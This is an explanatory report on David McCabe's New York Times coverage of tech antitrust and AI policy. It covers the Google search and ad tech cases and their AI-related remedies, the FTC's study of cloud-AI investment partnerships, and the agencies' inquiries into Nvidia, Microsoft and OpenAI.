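# David McCabe's New York Times Reporting on AI Regulation and Tech Antitrust

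## David McCabe's career and the law behind the reporting

David McCabe covers technology policy from the Washington bureau of The New York Times. He joined the paper in 2019 after covering the same field at The Hill and Axios. He writes about how courts, federal agencies, Congress and the White House deal with the largest technology companies. Much of that work concerns antitrust law, which prohibits monopolization, restraints of trade and mergers that harm competition.

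Antitrust coverage can include news about AI policy because the government has brought monopolization suits against several of the companies that build or finance the leading AI systems. A judge who orders one of them to change its business can also change the AI market. In the case over Google's search engine, a federal judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. McCabe noted in a May 2026 article on Google's appeal that those competitors could include chatbots like ChatGPT. Vogel (2026), a lawyer who blogs about technology, quoted the article at length in *Google appeals landmark ruling that Google had a monopoly on Search!*.

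### From The Hill to the Times

Most of what is public about McCabe's early career comes from the Times's hiring announcement of August 5, 2019, by the business editor Ellen Pollock and the technology editor Pui-Wing Tam. Roush (2019) reprinted it on the trade site Talking Biz News as *NY Times hires McCabe to cover tech policy*. McCabe was a politics intern at The Huffington Post and also interned in radio. He reported on tech policy and breaking news at The Hill, a Washington newspaper that covers Congress, and then worked at Axios, a news site known for short, bulleted articles.

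The editors praised McCabe for noticing early, while at Axios, that opinion was turning against the tech companies and that people on the left were already worried about Amazon's reach. They also praised his resulting reporting on how the companies tried to shape the debate. The editors named no articles in the announcement, but the debate they described is easy to identify. In 2017 Lina Khan, then a law student, published a widely read article arguing that antitrust enforcers were too focused on consumer prices to see the danger in Amazon's size. Four years later she was running the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law.

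The editors also mentioned scoops, including the behind-the-scenes story of how the White House tried to calm tech companies' fears about trade. Axios' *Scoop* (2018), published on August 7, closely fits that description, though the match is based only on its subject. It described a private meeting the week before, where White House officials assured tech industry representatives that President Trump's trade policies would eventually help their businesses. Much of the meeting was about tariffs on China. The industry's lobbyists had been pressing the administration to soften its stance. The article relied on multiple unnamed sources.

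During the first Trump administration, Axios' *Tech is at war with the world* credited McCabe with an interview in which Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, raised concerns about the power of the big tech companies. An Axios newsletter also summarized his report on Tom Wheeler, who led the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama and introduced its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favoring some online services over others. Wheeler called it "painful" to watch that legacy being undone and warned, "Major local monopolies will be told it is fair to discriminate". McCabe also covered a dispute, part of the net neutrality fight, over whether cyberattacks had slowed the commission's website while the public was trying to comment.

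The worry about concentrated power that McCabe was covering came from both parties. Cruz was a conservative, Wheeler was a Democratic appointee, and the talk about Amazon came from the left. Cruz now chairs the Senate committee that oversees the FTC.

The Times hired McCabe to cover that worry full time alongside Cecilia Kang, who was already on the beat. The announcement described the beat as the activity in Washington around "checking the power of the world's biggest tech companies". It listed antitrust, privacy, hate speech, misinformation and the companies' efforts to influence the discussion, but not AI. The federal government had not yet filed any of the big monopolization suits that McCabe would later spend much of his time covering. The first came in October 2020, about a year after he started.

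Prowly's *David McCabe*, an entry in a database that publicists use to find journalists, gives McCabe's current title and headlines from 2025. Nearly all the headlines concern Google or Meta, including the Justice Department's request for a breakup of Google, the testimony of Google's chief executive, and Meta's defense at trial. One exception is about the sale of TikTok. Another headline, "Why the A.I. Race Could Be Upended by a Judge's Decision on Google", connects the antitrust cases to AI. The database does not show co-authors, and several Times reporters cover these subjects, so the list is better evidence of what McCabe covers than of who wrote each article.

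McCabe's credits for individual articles are firmer. *U.S. trust-busters target GenAI triumvirate* (2024), an item on the site ped30, names McCabe as the author of "U.S. Clears Way for Antitrust Inquiries of Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI", which the Times published on June 5, 2024. The latest article clearly credited to McCabe is "Google Appeals Landmark Ruling Declaring It a Monopolist in Search" (May 22, 2026), which Vogel quotes. McCabe may well have published more since.

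### Reporting and personal opinion

Vogel introduces the quoted passage as "comments from Reporter David McCabe", an easy but misleading mistake. The passage reports a judge's decision and Google's argument in response. The claim that the ruling was "as basic an error of antitrust law as a court can make" is Google's opinion, which McCabe judged newsworthy and attributed to the company.

A news reporter's choice of subjects and sources reveals something about the reporter. McCabe's subject is a weak clue, because the Times hired him to cover it and editors have a say in what gets covered. His interviews with Cruz and Wheeler show that he could get both to talk, but they aren't evidence that he agreed with either.

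The framing of the articles comes closest to showing McCabe's own views. The May 2026 article says the Google cases produced the first major antitrust rulings against a tech giant in the modern internet era. That is the article's own judgment of how much the rulings matter, not a court's or a company's. But it is weak evidence of which side McCabe would favor, because a person can think a ruling is important and also think it is wrong. Headlines are even weaker evidence, because editors write them at most newspapers.

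Interviews or panels in which McCabe gives his own views on AI are hard to find, if any exist. His opinion of the technology, and of how the government should treat it, is best considered unknown.

### Who enforces the law, and what Section 2 requires

The Justice Department and the FTC share federal enforcement of antitrust law. The Justice Department is part of the executive branch and can bring both criminal and civil cases. The FTC has only civil powers, but it also protects consumers from unfair and deceptive practices. The agency called itself "a cop on the beat for our markets" in *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), delivered to Cruz's committee in April. State attorneys general can also sue, and they often join the federal cases.

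Because the agencies' powers overlap, they use a process called clearance to decide which of them will investigate a company, so that they don't both do it. "Clears Way" in McCabe's June 2024 headline means that the agencies had agreed on which of them would investigate which companies. Such an agreement is not an accusation that any company broke the law.

The suits that matter most for McCabe's reporting are the Justice Department's against Google over search (October 2020), Google over advertising technology (January 2023) and Apple (March 2024), and the FTC's against Meta (December 2020) and Amazon (September 2023). Three of the five began under President Biden, and ABC News' *Why is the Biden administration going after Big Tech?* (2024) appeared in the week of the Apple suit. The other two, against Google over search and against Meta, began under President Trump. According to the law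 firm Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly*, the FTC sued Meta at the end of Trump's first term and filed an amended complaint in August 2021 under Khan, which the firm reads as a sign of support from both parties.

All five cases rely at least in part on Section 2 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 law. Section 2 makes it illegal to gain or keep a monopoly by excluding rivals, but not merely to have one. The Supreme Court set out the standard test in *United States v. Grinnell* (1966). The government must prove that a company holds monopoly power in a defined market and that it acquired or kept that power willfully, rather than through a better product, business skill or luck.

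Market definition can decide an antitrust case, because a company with 90 percent of a narrow market may have 20 percent of a broad one. The FTC said that Meta monopolized "personal social networking", roughly the business of keeping up with friends and family online. In the ruling reported in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals*, the judge wrote that with apps surging and receding, the agency had understandably struggled to fix that market's boundaries. He also wrote that whatever power Meta had in the past, "the agency must show that it continues to hold such power now", and found that the FTC had not. Because technology markets change faster than antitrust cases proceed, the government is likely to have trouble meeting this requirement again.

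Most of the argument about conduct concerns the second element, exclusion. A company can lawfully gain a strong position through acquisitions. In the advertising technology case, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had broken the law but rejected the government's claim about its purchases of DoubleClick and Admeld. NewsNation's *Google's digital ad network declared an illegal monopoly* quotes her as finding that the purchases had helped Google gain monopoly power but were "insufficient, when viewed in isolation" to prove that it had done so through "exclusionary practices". Jenner & Block's *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC*, another law firm's analysis, adds that Brinkema judged Google's conduct by its cumulative effect, so acts that might be lawful individually could still count as parts of a strategy.

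Courts also have to judge conduct that hurts rivals but helps customers. They usually use the method that the federal appeals court in Washington set out in the Microsoft case in 2001. The government must first show that the conduct harmed competition. The company may then offer a legitimate reason for it, such as a better or cheaper product. If the company does so, the government must rebut that reason or show that the harm outweighs the benefit.

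This explains how Google framed its appeal. In the filing, as quoted in McCabe's article, Google credits its search engine to "hard work, bold innovation and shrewd business decisions". That wording nearly restates the *Grinnell* exception, so Google is arguing that it acted lawfully under the Supreme Court's own test.

### From investigation to appeal

A case starts with an investigation, usually confidential, in which the agency can compel companies to hand over documents and answer questions. Many investigations lead to no further action, so news that one has opened, like McCabe's June 2024 report, means only that further action is possible.

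If the agency decides to sue, it files a complaint alleging what the company did. A judge may dismiss the complaint before trial if the allegations would not amount to a violation or lack enough factual support. A judge dismissed the FTC's first complaint against Meta in June 2021, so the agency filed an amended one in August. If the complaint survives, the two sides exchange evidence, and the case goes to trial unless they settle. Judges decided the Google search and Meta cases without juries.

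The first major ruling is on liability, or whether the company broke the law. If the judge finds that it did not, as in the Meta case, the trial court's work is over. If the judge finds that it did, the judge holds further proceedings to decide on a remedy, which is what the court orders to restore competition. Remedies are broadly either structural or behavioral. A structural remedy separates part of the company, for instance by forcing it to sell a business. A behavioral remedy leaves the company whole but requires it to change its conduct, for example by sharing data or dropping certain contracts.

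The government can win on liability without getting the remedy it wants. After the advertising technology ruling in April 2025, NewsNation observed that the finding on DoubleClick and Admeld might help Google resist a forced sale. On September 2, 2026, Judge Brinkema declined to make Google spin off its ad network business. Axios' *Google won't be forced to break up its ads business* (2026) called the decision a massive win for the company, which will have to accept behavioral remedies that the judge had yet to specify.

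Either side can appeal, but generally only after the trial judge has decided the remedy. The remedies ruling came in September 2025 (the article that Vogel quotes misdates it to 2024), so Google did not appeal the 2024 liability ruling until 2026. It filed its notice on January 16 and asked for the ruling to be put on hold during the appeal. The appeals court takes about a year to decide a case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). On February 3, the Justice Department and a group of states also filed notices of appeal. They had won on liability but were unhappy with the remedy, which Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) described as only modest limits on Google's contracts.

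Appeals judges mostly review whether the trial judge applied the law correctly, rather than holding a new trial, and they can uphold one part of a decision while discarding another. In the Microsoft case, the appeals court agreed that the company had illegally kept its monopoly but threw out the order to break it up. The same court now has the Google search case. The parties were still filing papers on October 21, 2026, six years after the original complaint, based on the date on a document posted by the Justice Department (2026).

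## The Google search case and the arrival of AI chatbots

The Google search case is about default agreements, contracts under which a company pays to have its product preset on a phone or browser. When Google first licensed its search engine to Apple, Apple was free to preload competing search engines too. In 2005 Google worried that Yahoo might replace it, so it began paying Apple a share of its advertising revenue to be the only default, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026). It later paid other browser makers, phone manufacturers and wireless carriers as well. By 2021 it was paying $26.3 billion a year, almost four times all of its other search costs combined.

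The government argues that these payments feed a loop. Few people change the default search engine on their phone, and many don't know they have one, so being the default brings in queries. Data on those queries and the results people click on helps improve which pages a search engine collects and how it ranks them. Better results attract more users and more advertising money, some of which pays for the next round of default agreements. Rivals get few queries, so they can't improve much, and with weaker results they can't win users or outbid Google for defaults.

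Google's share of US searches rose from 80 percent in 2009 to nearly 90 percent in 2020, and it was nearly 95 percent on mobile devices. Microsoft's Bing, in second place, had 6 percent overall and 1.3 percent on mobile. Having the best search engine could also explain Google's rising share, but this explanation is hard to separate from the government's, which holds that the payments are part of the reason Google's results are better. The Apple executive Eddy Cue later gave testimony that either side could have used, saying that Apple has to pick "what's best for our customers, and today, that is still Google".

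### The 2024 ruling

Eleven states joined the Justice Department's October 2020 suit, and 38 more states and territories filed a similar one about two months later. After a trial in the fall of 2023, Judge Amit Mehta ruled on August 5, 2024, that Google had violated Section 2 of the Sherman Act in the markets for general search and for the text ads that appear alongside search results.

Mehta summarized his reasoning a year later in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Half of all US queries went through defaults that Google's contracts controlled, and another 20 percent went to Google through copies of Chrome that users had downloaded themselves. The contracts kept rivals from getting the data they needed and discouraged other companies from investing in search. Google argued that the contracts improved the user experience and encouraged competition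 in related markets, but Mehta didn't accept either justification. He sided with Google on one claim by the states, about a tool for managing search ads, and declined to punish the company for failing to preserve evidence.

AI hardly came up in the trial or in the ruling that Google was a monopolist. Lima-Strong (2025), in *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*, counted two mentions of ChatGPT in the 286-page ruling and none of OpenAI, Anthropic or Perplexity. No trial witness testified that chatbots were a near-term threat to search engines. But in the week of the ruling, ABC News' *A judge has branded Google a monopolist* raised the possibility that AI would change search faster than any judge could.

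McCabe may have written the Times's news stories on the 2024 ruling and the 2025 remedies ruling, but this is unconfirmed. There is somewhat better evidence that he wrote an article published between the two.

### McCabe's May 2025 article

The New York Times (2025) published "Why the A.I. Race Could Be Upended by a Judge's Decision on Google" on May 1, in the second week of the remedies hearing. The Prowly database credits McCabe, who may have had co-authors. *How Google's Antitrust Case Could Upend the A.I. Race* is a repost of the full text, and its opening matches the passage in OODA Loop's *Why the A.I. Race Could Be Upended by a Judge's Decision*.

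The article's main claim is that a lawsuit over Google's two decades of dominance in search had "effectively turned into a fight about the future", over whether Google would also dominate chatbots. According to the article, Mehta's response to the arguments about AI could change who led the technology.

The court proceedings amply supported this. The government's first witness, the computer scientist Gregory Durrett, gave Mehta a crash course in AI. The first substantial question to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was about AI, and the subject came up more than two dozen times in his 90 minutes of testimony.

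The government presented documents showing that in 2024 Google had considered paying wireless carriers and phone makers to give Gemini, its chatbot, prime placement on devices, as it had done for its search engine. It dropped the plan after Mehta's August ruling and later made a separate deal with Samsung. A Google executive testified that Samsung could still work with other AI companies.

Under the terms described in Mehta's later opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Google pays Samsung fixed sums, a bounty for each device and a share of Gemini's revenue. In return, Samsung preinstalls Gemini and makes it the assistant that opens when a user holds down the side button. Samsung can offer competing assistants and can leave the deal each year. Google was therefore still paying to be the default, but without the exclusivity that had caused its legal trouble in search.

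Rival AI companies complained about their access to search data and to phones. Nicholas Turley, the head of product for ChatGPT, testified that OpenAI had asked Google for access to its search data and that Google had refused, citing "too many complexities". He said the data would help OpenAI "build a better product faster", and that the company would also be interested in buying Chrome. Dmitry Shevelenko of Perplexity, an AI search company, said that one phone company liked Perplexity's assistant but "can't get out of their Google obligations".

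Both witnesses worked for companies that stood to gain from a tough remedy. (The Times has a copyright suit against OpenAI, which the article disclosed.) But Google's own conduct lends some support to Shevelenko's complaint. Only weeks before the hearing, Google sent letters to three Android partners waiving contract terms that had limited how they could preinstall and promote rival assistants. Perplexity had also reached a deal with Motorola by then, though its app would not appear on the home screen.

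A chatbot company might want data from a search engine because language models sometimes make things up and are trained on text that soon goes out of date. To compensate, a chatbot can turn a user's question into search queries, send them to a search engine and base its answer on the results. Engineers call this grounding, and it works badly if the search results are bad. Turley testified that quality problems with outside search providers had pushed OpenAI to build its own index of the web. Google sells a grounding service, but customers receive only information drawn from the ranked results, not the results themselves.

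Google answered that the AI market was already competitive. Its lead lawyer, John Schmidtlein, said in his opening statement that ChatGPT was "doing just fine without any of the remedies in this case". Michigan Public (2025) quoted Lee-Anne Mulholland, a Google vice president, as saying that AI had "already rapidly reshaped the industry".

The usage figures support Google on this point. According to the article, Gemini had more than 350 million monthly users, but OpenAI estimated that in December 2024 ChatGPT had about 85 percent of the US market and Gemini had 7 percent. Google estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT was getting 1.2 billion queries a day and Gemini about 140 million.

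### Mehta's order

On September 2, 2025, Mehta gave the government much less than it had asked for, but more than the three-year ban on exclusive contracts that Google had proposed.

| Measure | Government's request | Mehta's order |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Immediate sale | No sale |
| Android | Sale if the other remedies failed or Google evaded them | No sale |
| Exclusive contracts | Ban | Ban, covering Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and Gemini |
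| Payments for placement | Ban on search-related payments, with one limited exception | Payments can continue, but Google can't require placement for more than a year |
| Search data | Sharing of index, user and advertising data | Sharing of some index and user data, but no advertising data |
| Search results and text ads | Licenses for rivals | Licenses, largely on ordinary commercial terms |
| Website publishers | Right to keep content out of Google's search index and AI training | No new rights |
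| Acquisitions and investments | Advance notice of certain deals | No notice |
| Duration | Up to 10 years | Six years |

The data and licenses are for "qualified competitors," which must meet data security standards, have a plan to compete with Google in search or search ads, and pose no risk to national security.

AI led Mehta to broaden the order to cover chatbots, over Google's objection that they were outside the markets it had monopolized. He relied on the Microsoft case, in which a judge had extended the remedy to server and network computing because it looked like the next threat to Microsoft's monopoly. Under the government's draft definition, OpenAI arguably wouldn't have qualified for Google's data, since people use ChatGPT for much more than search. Mehta rewrote the definition so that makers of generative AI products clearly could qualify.

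But AI also made Mehta more cautious. He found that the AI market was "highly competitive", that its companies had plenty of capital, and that Google's models had no distinct advantage in accuracy or on other technical benchmarks. Lima-Strong noted that market conditions gave Mehta "hope that Google will not simply outbid competitors" if better products came along. Mehta also said he was prepared to revisit the payment ban if competition didn't recover.

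It's easy to overstate how much AI chatbots influenced the ruling, because Mehta's reasons for two of his decisions would hold if chatbots didn't exist. He said that Google could keep Chrome and Android because it hadn't used them to carry out any illegal restraint. He allowed Google's payments because cutting them off would badly hurt the companies that receive them, as well as consumers.

The May 2025 article was right about what the two sides were fighting over. "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," Mehta wrote in his ruling, and he described the proceedings as being as much about keeping Google's dominance out of AI as about competition among search engines. The headline's suggestion that the decision could upend the AI race looks much too strong, at least so far, since Google kept its browser and its ability to pay for placement. Google's past conduct also limited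 the remedies aimed at the future more than the article's framing suggests. Mehta rejected the measures on publishers and investments because he found they had nothing to do with Google's violations.

The Gemini deal that Google abandoned after the 2024 ruling may be the detail in the article that holds up best. Mehta also noted that the proceedings had changed Google's behavior, citing its revised contracts. The case was affecting how Google distributed its AI products before the court ordered any remedies.

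### Does AI weaken Google's monopoly?

Later in the hearing, Cue testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. He didn't think existing search engines could compete for the Safari default, but thought companies like OpenAI and Perplexity might.

Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers on its results page, had increased US searches by 1.5 to 2 percent. Microsoft had added AI to Bing and believed it had closed the quality gap with Google on desktop computers, but no new distributor had made Bing its default, and Mehta knew of no gain in its market share. People weren't yet using chatbots much to find a particular website or to shop. Search engines make their ad money from shopping searches, and both Pichai and Cue expected chatbots to move into shopping.

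Mehta concluded only that AI technologies "may yet prove to be game changers". AI changes quickly, and all of this evidence is from spring 2025 or earlier, so it can't settle how strong Google's position is now.

Commentators have been less restrained. Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* argued that sharing data would help rival search engines compete in a way that companies are no longer likely to try. That seems wrong about the data, since OpenAI asked Google for it. Bloomberg Law's *Don't Expect AI To Disrupt Google's Monopoly on Search* (2025) recounted a theory from the hosts of the podcast *Acquired* that the botched launch of Bard, Google's first chatbot, ended up helping the company because Mehta later counted on AI to bring it new competition. The review was skeptical that AI would do so.

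Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who advised President Biden on technology, told WBHM's *What does the Google antitrust ruling mean for the future of AI?* that it wasn't clear the case would prevent Google from repeating in AI what it had done in search. Another interviewee thought Mehta was trusting competition from the new companies to solve the problem. This objection is strongest on payments, because a ban on exclusivity doesn't help a startup much if Google can outbid it for every default. Mehta acknowledged that distributors would have an incentive to stay with Google "because it can pay more".

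One argument for restraint is that judges are bad at this sort of prediction. Mehta wrote that the case required him to "gaze into a crystal ball", which is "not exactly a judge's forte". A mistaken sale would also be hard to undo, whereas a judge can add a payment ban later. In *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, Melamed (2025) judged that Mehta had mostly matched the remedy to the violation and was right not to order a breakup, but found inconsistencies in the part of the order that ended the illegal agreements.

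Vaheesan (2026) took the opposite view in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, written after a second judge declined to break up Google. Vaheesan argued that the judges had found that Google broke the law and then let it keep its "dangerous competitive weapons". Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both Google cases.

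In the second case, over advertising technology, Judge Brinkema has now specified the behavioral remedies in an order that became public on September 16, 2026. The order requires Google to open up its ad placement business. The Justice Department praised it but left open an appeal of the refusal to order a breakup, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Google has its own appeal, which came up in a related suit by publishers, as reported in Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. Federal enforcers have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up major technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

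### Compliance and appeals as of December 2026

Mehta entered the final judgment in the search case on December 5, 2025, but the part that matters most to AI companies, the requirement that Google share data and search results with competitors, has been slow to take effect. Google asked him to pause the sharing during its appeal. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reported that Mehta refused in May 2026 because the sharing was still months away and nobody could yet point to concrete harm. The Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask for a pause again.

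A five-member technical committee is helping to oversee the order. Companies that want Google's data submit information to the committee, and in June Mehta limited how much of that information Google can see, according to Law360's running record of the case, *United States of America et al v. Google LLC*. In April, he had wondered aloud whether changes in technology would require further changes to the order. The two sides were still arguing in the fall over what the order requires. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reported that Google complained enforcers were demanding more than Mehta had intended.

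On appeal, Google still mainly argues that it won fairly. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes the company as saying, "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". Google also contends that a contract can't be exclusive if it lets the other company deal with rivals. The government replies that the Microsoft decision treated default agreements as exclusive, and that even a company with the best product and price may not use contracts to hobble its competitors.

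The government's own appeal no longer seeks a sale of Chrome and asks only for a ban on Google's payments for default placement. In its view, the Supreme Court's *du Pont* decision requires a judge to determine first what would restore competition, and to consider harm to Apple or Mozilla only when choosing between remedies that would each achieve that. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Mehta weighed the harm without deciding whether a remedy could work with the payments still in place. He could still impose a ban later, but the department argues that waiting is risky because Google may use its monopoly profits to shut out AI products while they are still a threat. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes a filing in which the states warn that Google would remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive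 conduct".

In October 2026 the Justice Department and Google jointly asked the court to hear the case as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Even on that schedule, a decision is unlikely before 2027.

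## The Federal Trade Commission's actions on AI deals, Meta and Amazon

The government sued Google over search contracts that went back 15 years, but the FTC tried to start sooner with AI. On January 25, 2024, little more than a year after ChatGPT came out, it ordered five companies to hand over information about Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in the AI company Anthropic. The orders began a 6(b) study, in which the agency compels companies to supply information without accusing them of breaking the law. The commissioners approved it 3-0, and the companies had 45 days to respond, according to the FTC.

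Communications Today's *FTC initiates investigation into tech giant’s AI arms race* is a reprint of the Times's article on the study. The reprint has no byline, so McCabe may have written it, but this is unconfirmed. According to the article, the investments had let the big companies form deep ties with smaller rivals "while dodging most government scrutiny". Microsoft had committed $13 billion for what was effectively a 49 percent stake in OpenAI and had kept its share below half because of antitrust concerns.

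The article also mentioned that OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, two months earlier. Microsoft's chief executive advised Altman and offered to hire him, which made people wonder how much influence Microsoft had over a company it didn't own.

### Why a partnership can raise competition concerns

Companies planning a large merger usually have to notify the FTC and the Justice Department in advance, which gives the agencies a chance to sue to stop it. Many smaller or unusual deals don't have to be reported. Purchases of non-voting stock are generally exempt, for instance, and Amazon and Google reportedly hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. But these deals can still be illegal. The Clayton Act, the main US merger law, covers purchases of part of a company if they may substantially lessen competition, and the Sherman Act covers contracts that do so.

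Cloud companies rent out the computing power that AI developers need. A cloud company that owns a large share of one developer profits when that developer does well, so it has less reason to rent scarce chips to the developer's rivals. It may also see the developer's technology and finances while building competing models. FTC technology staff pointed out that all three investors in the study were building such models.

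The study ended in January 2025 with the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a staff report that drew on the companies' internal documents. The developers had promised to spend much of the money invested in them on their investors' cloud services. Google had invested a reported $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had reportedly committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. One cloud company noted that it was taking little risk, since it could resell or use any infrastructure its partner didn't need. At least one developer couldn't release a new model on its own before offering it on its partner's cloud.

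These terms could make it hard for a developer to change cloud providers. They could also be a reasonable exchange for computing power that a startup couldn't otherwise afford. Microsoft's Rima Alaily told the Times that partnerships like the one with OpenAI were "promoting competition and accelerating innovation". A Google spokesman hoped the study would expose companies with a history of locking in customers, and pointed out that Microsoft had an exclusive license to OpenAI's models while Google had no such rights at Anthropic.

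The staff took no position on whether anyone had broken the law. All five commissioners voted to publish the report, but the two Republicans objected to its section on possible harms. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that section "speculation about what the future may hold" and advised readers to skip it. He had a point, since the study covered only three deals and the staff said analyzing the effect on competition was beyond its scope. But he also wrote that AI might be the biggest challenge yet to Big Tech's dominance, and that the agency had to make sure the incumbents didn't control the companies challenging them.

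President Trump made Ferguson chair of the FTC three days later. That August, Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a law firm's analysis, still described the report's significance as uncertain.

### The June 2024 scoop

During the study, the two agencies were also negotiating over which of them would investigate the AI companies. Before opening an antitrust investigation, each agency normally asks the other for clearance. The agency with more experience of the company or industry usually gets the case. If both want it, they negotiate, and sometimes they divide several companies between them at once.

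On June 5, 2024, McCabe (2024) reported in *U.S. Clears Way for Antitrust Inquiries of Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI* that the Justice Department and the FTC had agreed on which agency would lead each inquiry. The Justice Department would take Nvidia, the biggest maker of AI chips, and the FTC would take Microsoft and OpenAI. McCabe's sources were two unnamed people with knowledge of the matter who weren't authorized to discuss it publicly. The article also cites an unnamed FTC official on how the talks had gone. Both agencies and Nvidia declined to comment, and Microsoft and OpenAI didn't immediately respond.

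The article gave good evidence of how the agencies planned to divide the work, and the Justice Department's later pursuit of Nvidia is consistent with that plan. But McCabe reported that the agreement still had to be completed in the coming days, so "Clears Way" in the headline was slightly early. The article didn't describe any specific conduct that might be illegal, and clearance doesn't imply that there was any.

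Others guessed at the missing details. *U.S. to Probe AI Monopoly Concerns*, an item in an AI newsletter, suggested that the Justice Department might look at CUDA, the Nvidia software that makes it harder for programmers to switch to other chips. It suggested that the FTC might look at Microsoft's $650 million deal to hire most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI without buying the company.

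McCabe noted that after a similar agreement in 2019, the government investigated Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta and eventually sued all four. This precedent suggests that clearance deals at this level are serious, but four cases are a small sample, and the suits came about one to five years after the agreement.

In December 2023 the Times sued two of these companies, OpenAI and Microsoft, for using its articles to train AI models without permission. The suit was still pending in November 2026, according to the advocacy group Authors Alliance. The January 2024 article disclosed the suit in a parenthesis near the end. The June article didn't, at least in the full text that circulated on a mailing list the next day. The disclosure is also missing from The New York Times' *US clears way for antitrust inquiries of Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI* (2024), a shorter version that a Hawaii newspaper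 printed. The Times may have added a disclosure online later. The omission doesn't cast much doubt on the reported facts, but readers should have been told about the suit, especially as the paper had disclosed it in January and did so again in the May 2025 article on Google.

### The inquiries in 2026

Two and a half years after the scoop, neither agency appears to have brought an antitrust suit against any of the three companies.

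The Nvidia investigation is the most visible. It continued under President Trump and covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and whether it pressured chip buyers, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The Justice Department is also examining Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open AI models. Officials want to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and could use it against rivals. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and expects the deal to close in the first half of 2027.

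In December 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from the chip startup Groq and hired its founder and several other executives, but Groq remained in business. The Times reported on September 9, 2026, that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid antitrust review. McCabe's byline on that article is unconfirmed. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) put the deal's value at $17 billion, while Stan put it at $20 billion.

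Nvidia's deal with Groq is a clearer example of the problem in the partnership study, because Nvidia's license is non-exclusive and Groq still exists, so on paper there was no acquisition. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, noted that enforcers would have to argue that the arrangement worked as a merger, and that they could seek fines but probably wouldn't unwind it. A group of senators had urged the agencies to investigate. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) stressed that such deals are still subject to antitrust law even if they escape the usual notification process. Nvidia told reporters that the deal showed the American system rewarding entrepreneurs and benefiting consumers, but that doesn't really address whether the deal was designed to avoid review.

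Less is public about the FTC's part of the agreement. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that the agency had opened a broad investigation of Microsoft, covering AI, cloud computing and software licensing. Bloomberg also reported that the FTC was questioning Microsoft's competitors by early 2026. There is little sign of a separate antitrust case against OpenAI.

The FTC has a newer investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, which concerns possible harm to consumers rather than to competition. Ruberry (2026) reported it in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, a day after tech leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House.

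### Lina Khan's early intervention

The AI study followed from Lina Khan's general view that enforcers should act early. In a February 2024 interview that McCabe quoted, she said the FTC wanted to catch problems in AI "at the inception", before they became much harder to fix. The argument is that by the time a company is dominant, its rivals have given up, its customers depend on it, and a judge will hesitate to break it up. The appeals in the Google search case show how slow enforcement can be when it comes after a company is dominant.

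McCabe discussed Khan on The Daily, the Times's news podcast, while the FTC was in court in San Francisco trying to block one of the biggest deals in Silicon Valley's history. The episode's summary doesn't name the deal, but it was almost certainly Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of the video game company Activision Blizzard, which reached court there in June 2023. The summary calls Khan the architect of the lawsuit and describes a growing campaign "to finally rein in big tech". This framing is the program's and doesn't show whether McCabe thought the campaign was wise.

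The FTC argued that Microsoft would have reason to withhold popular games like *Call of Duty* from rival consoles and from cloud gaming services, a market just starting to develop. The judge found this unlikely, partly because Microsoft had signed agreements to keep supplying the games. The FTC lost, and Microsoft completed the purchase that October.

A smaller case had already shown how hard it is to win a case when intervening early. In July 2022 the FTC sued to stop Meta from buying Within, which made the virtual reality fitness app Supernatural. Meta had no comparable app, so the FTC based its case on potential rather than existing competition. It argued that Meta would otherwise have built its own app, giving users another choice, and that other companies were already competing harder because they feared it would.

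Meta replied that the market was young, with many competitors, and that it had no real plans to build such an app. Judge Edward Davila accepted the FTC's definition of the market and agreed that a merger can be illegal because it eliminates future competition. But the evidence didn't convince him that Meta would probably have entered the market on its own. Meta had the money and engineers but lacked fitness expertise and a studio for producing workouts. At the end of January 2023, he refused to block the deal. Meta completed it, and the FTC dropped its case.

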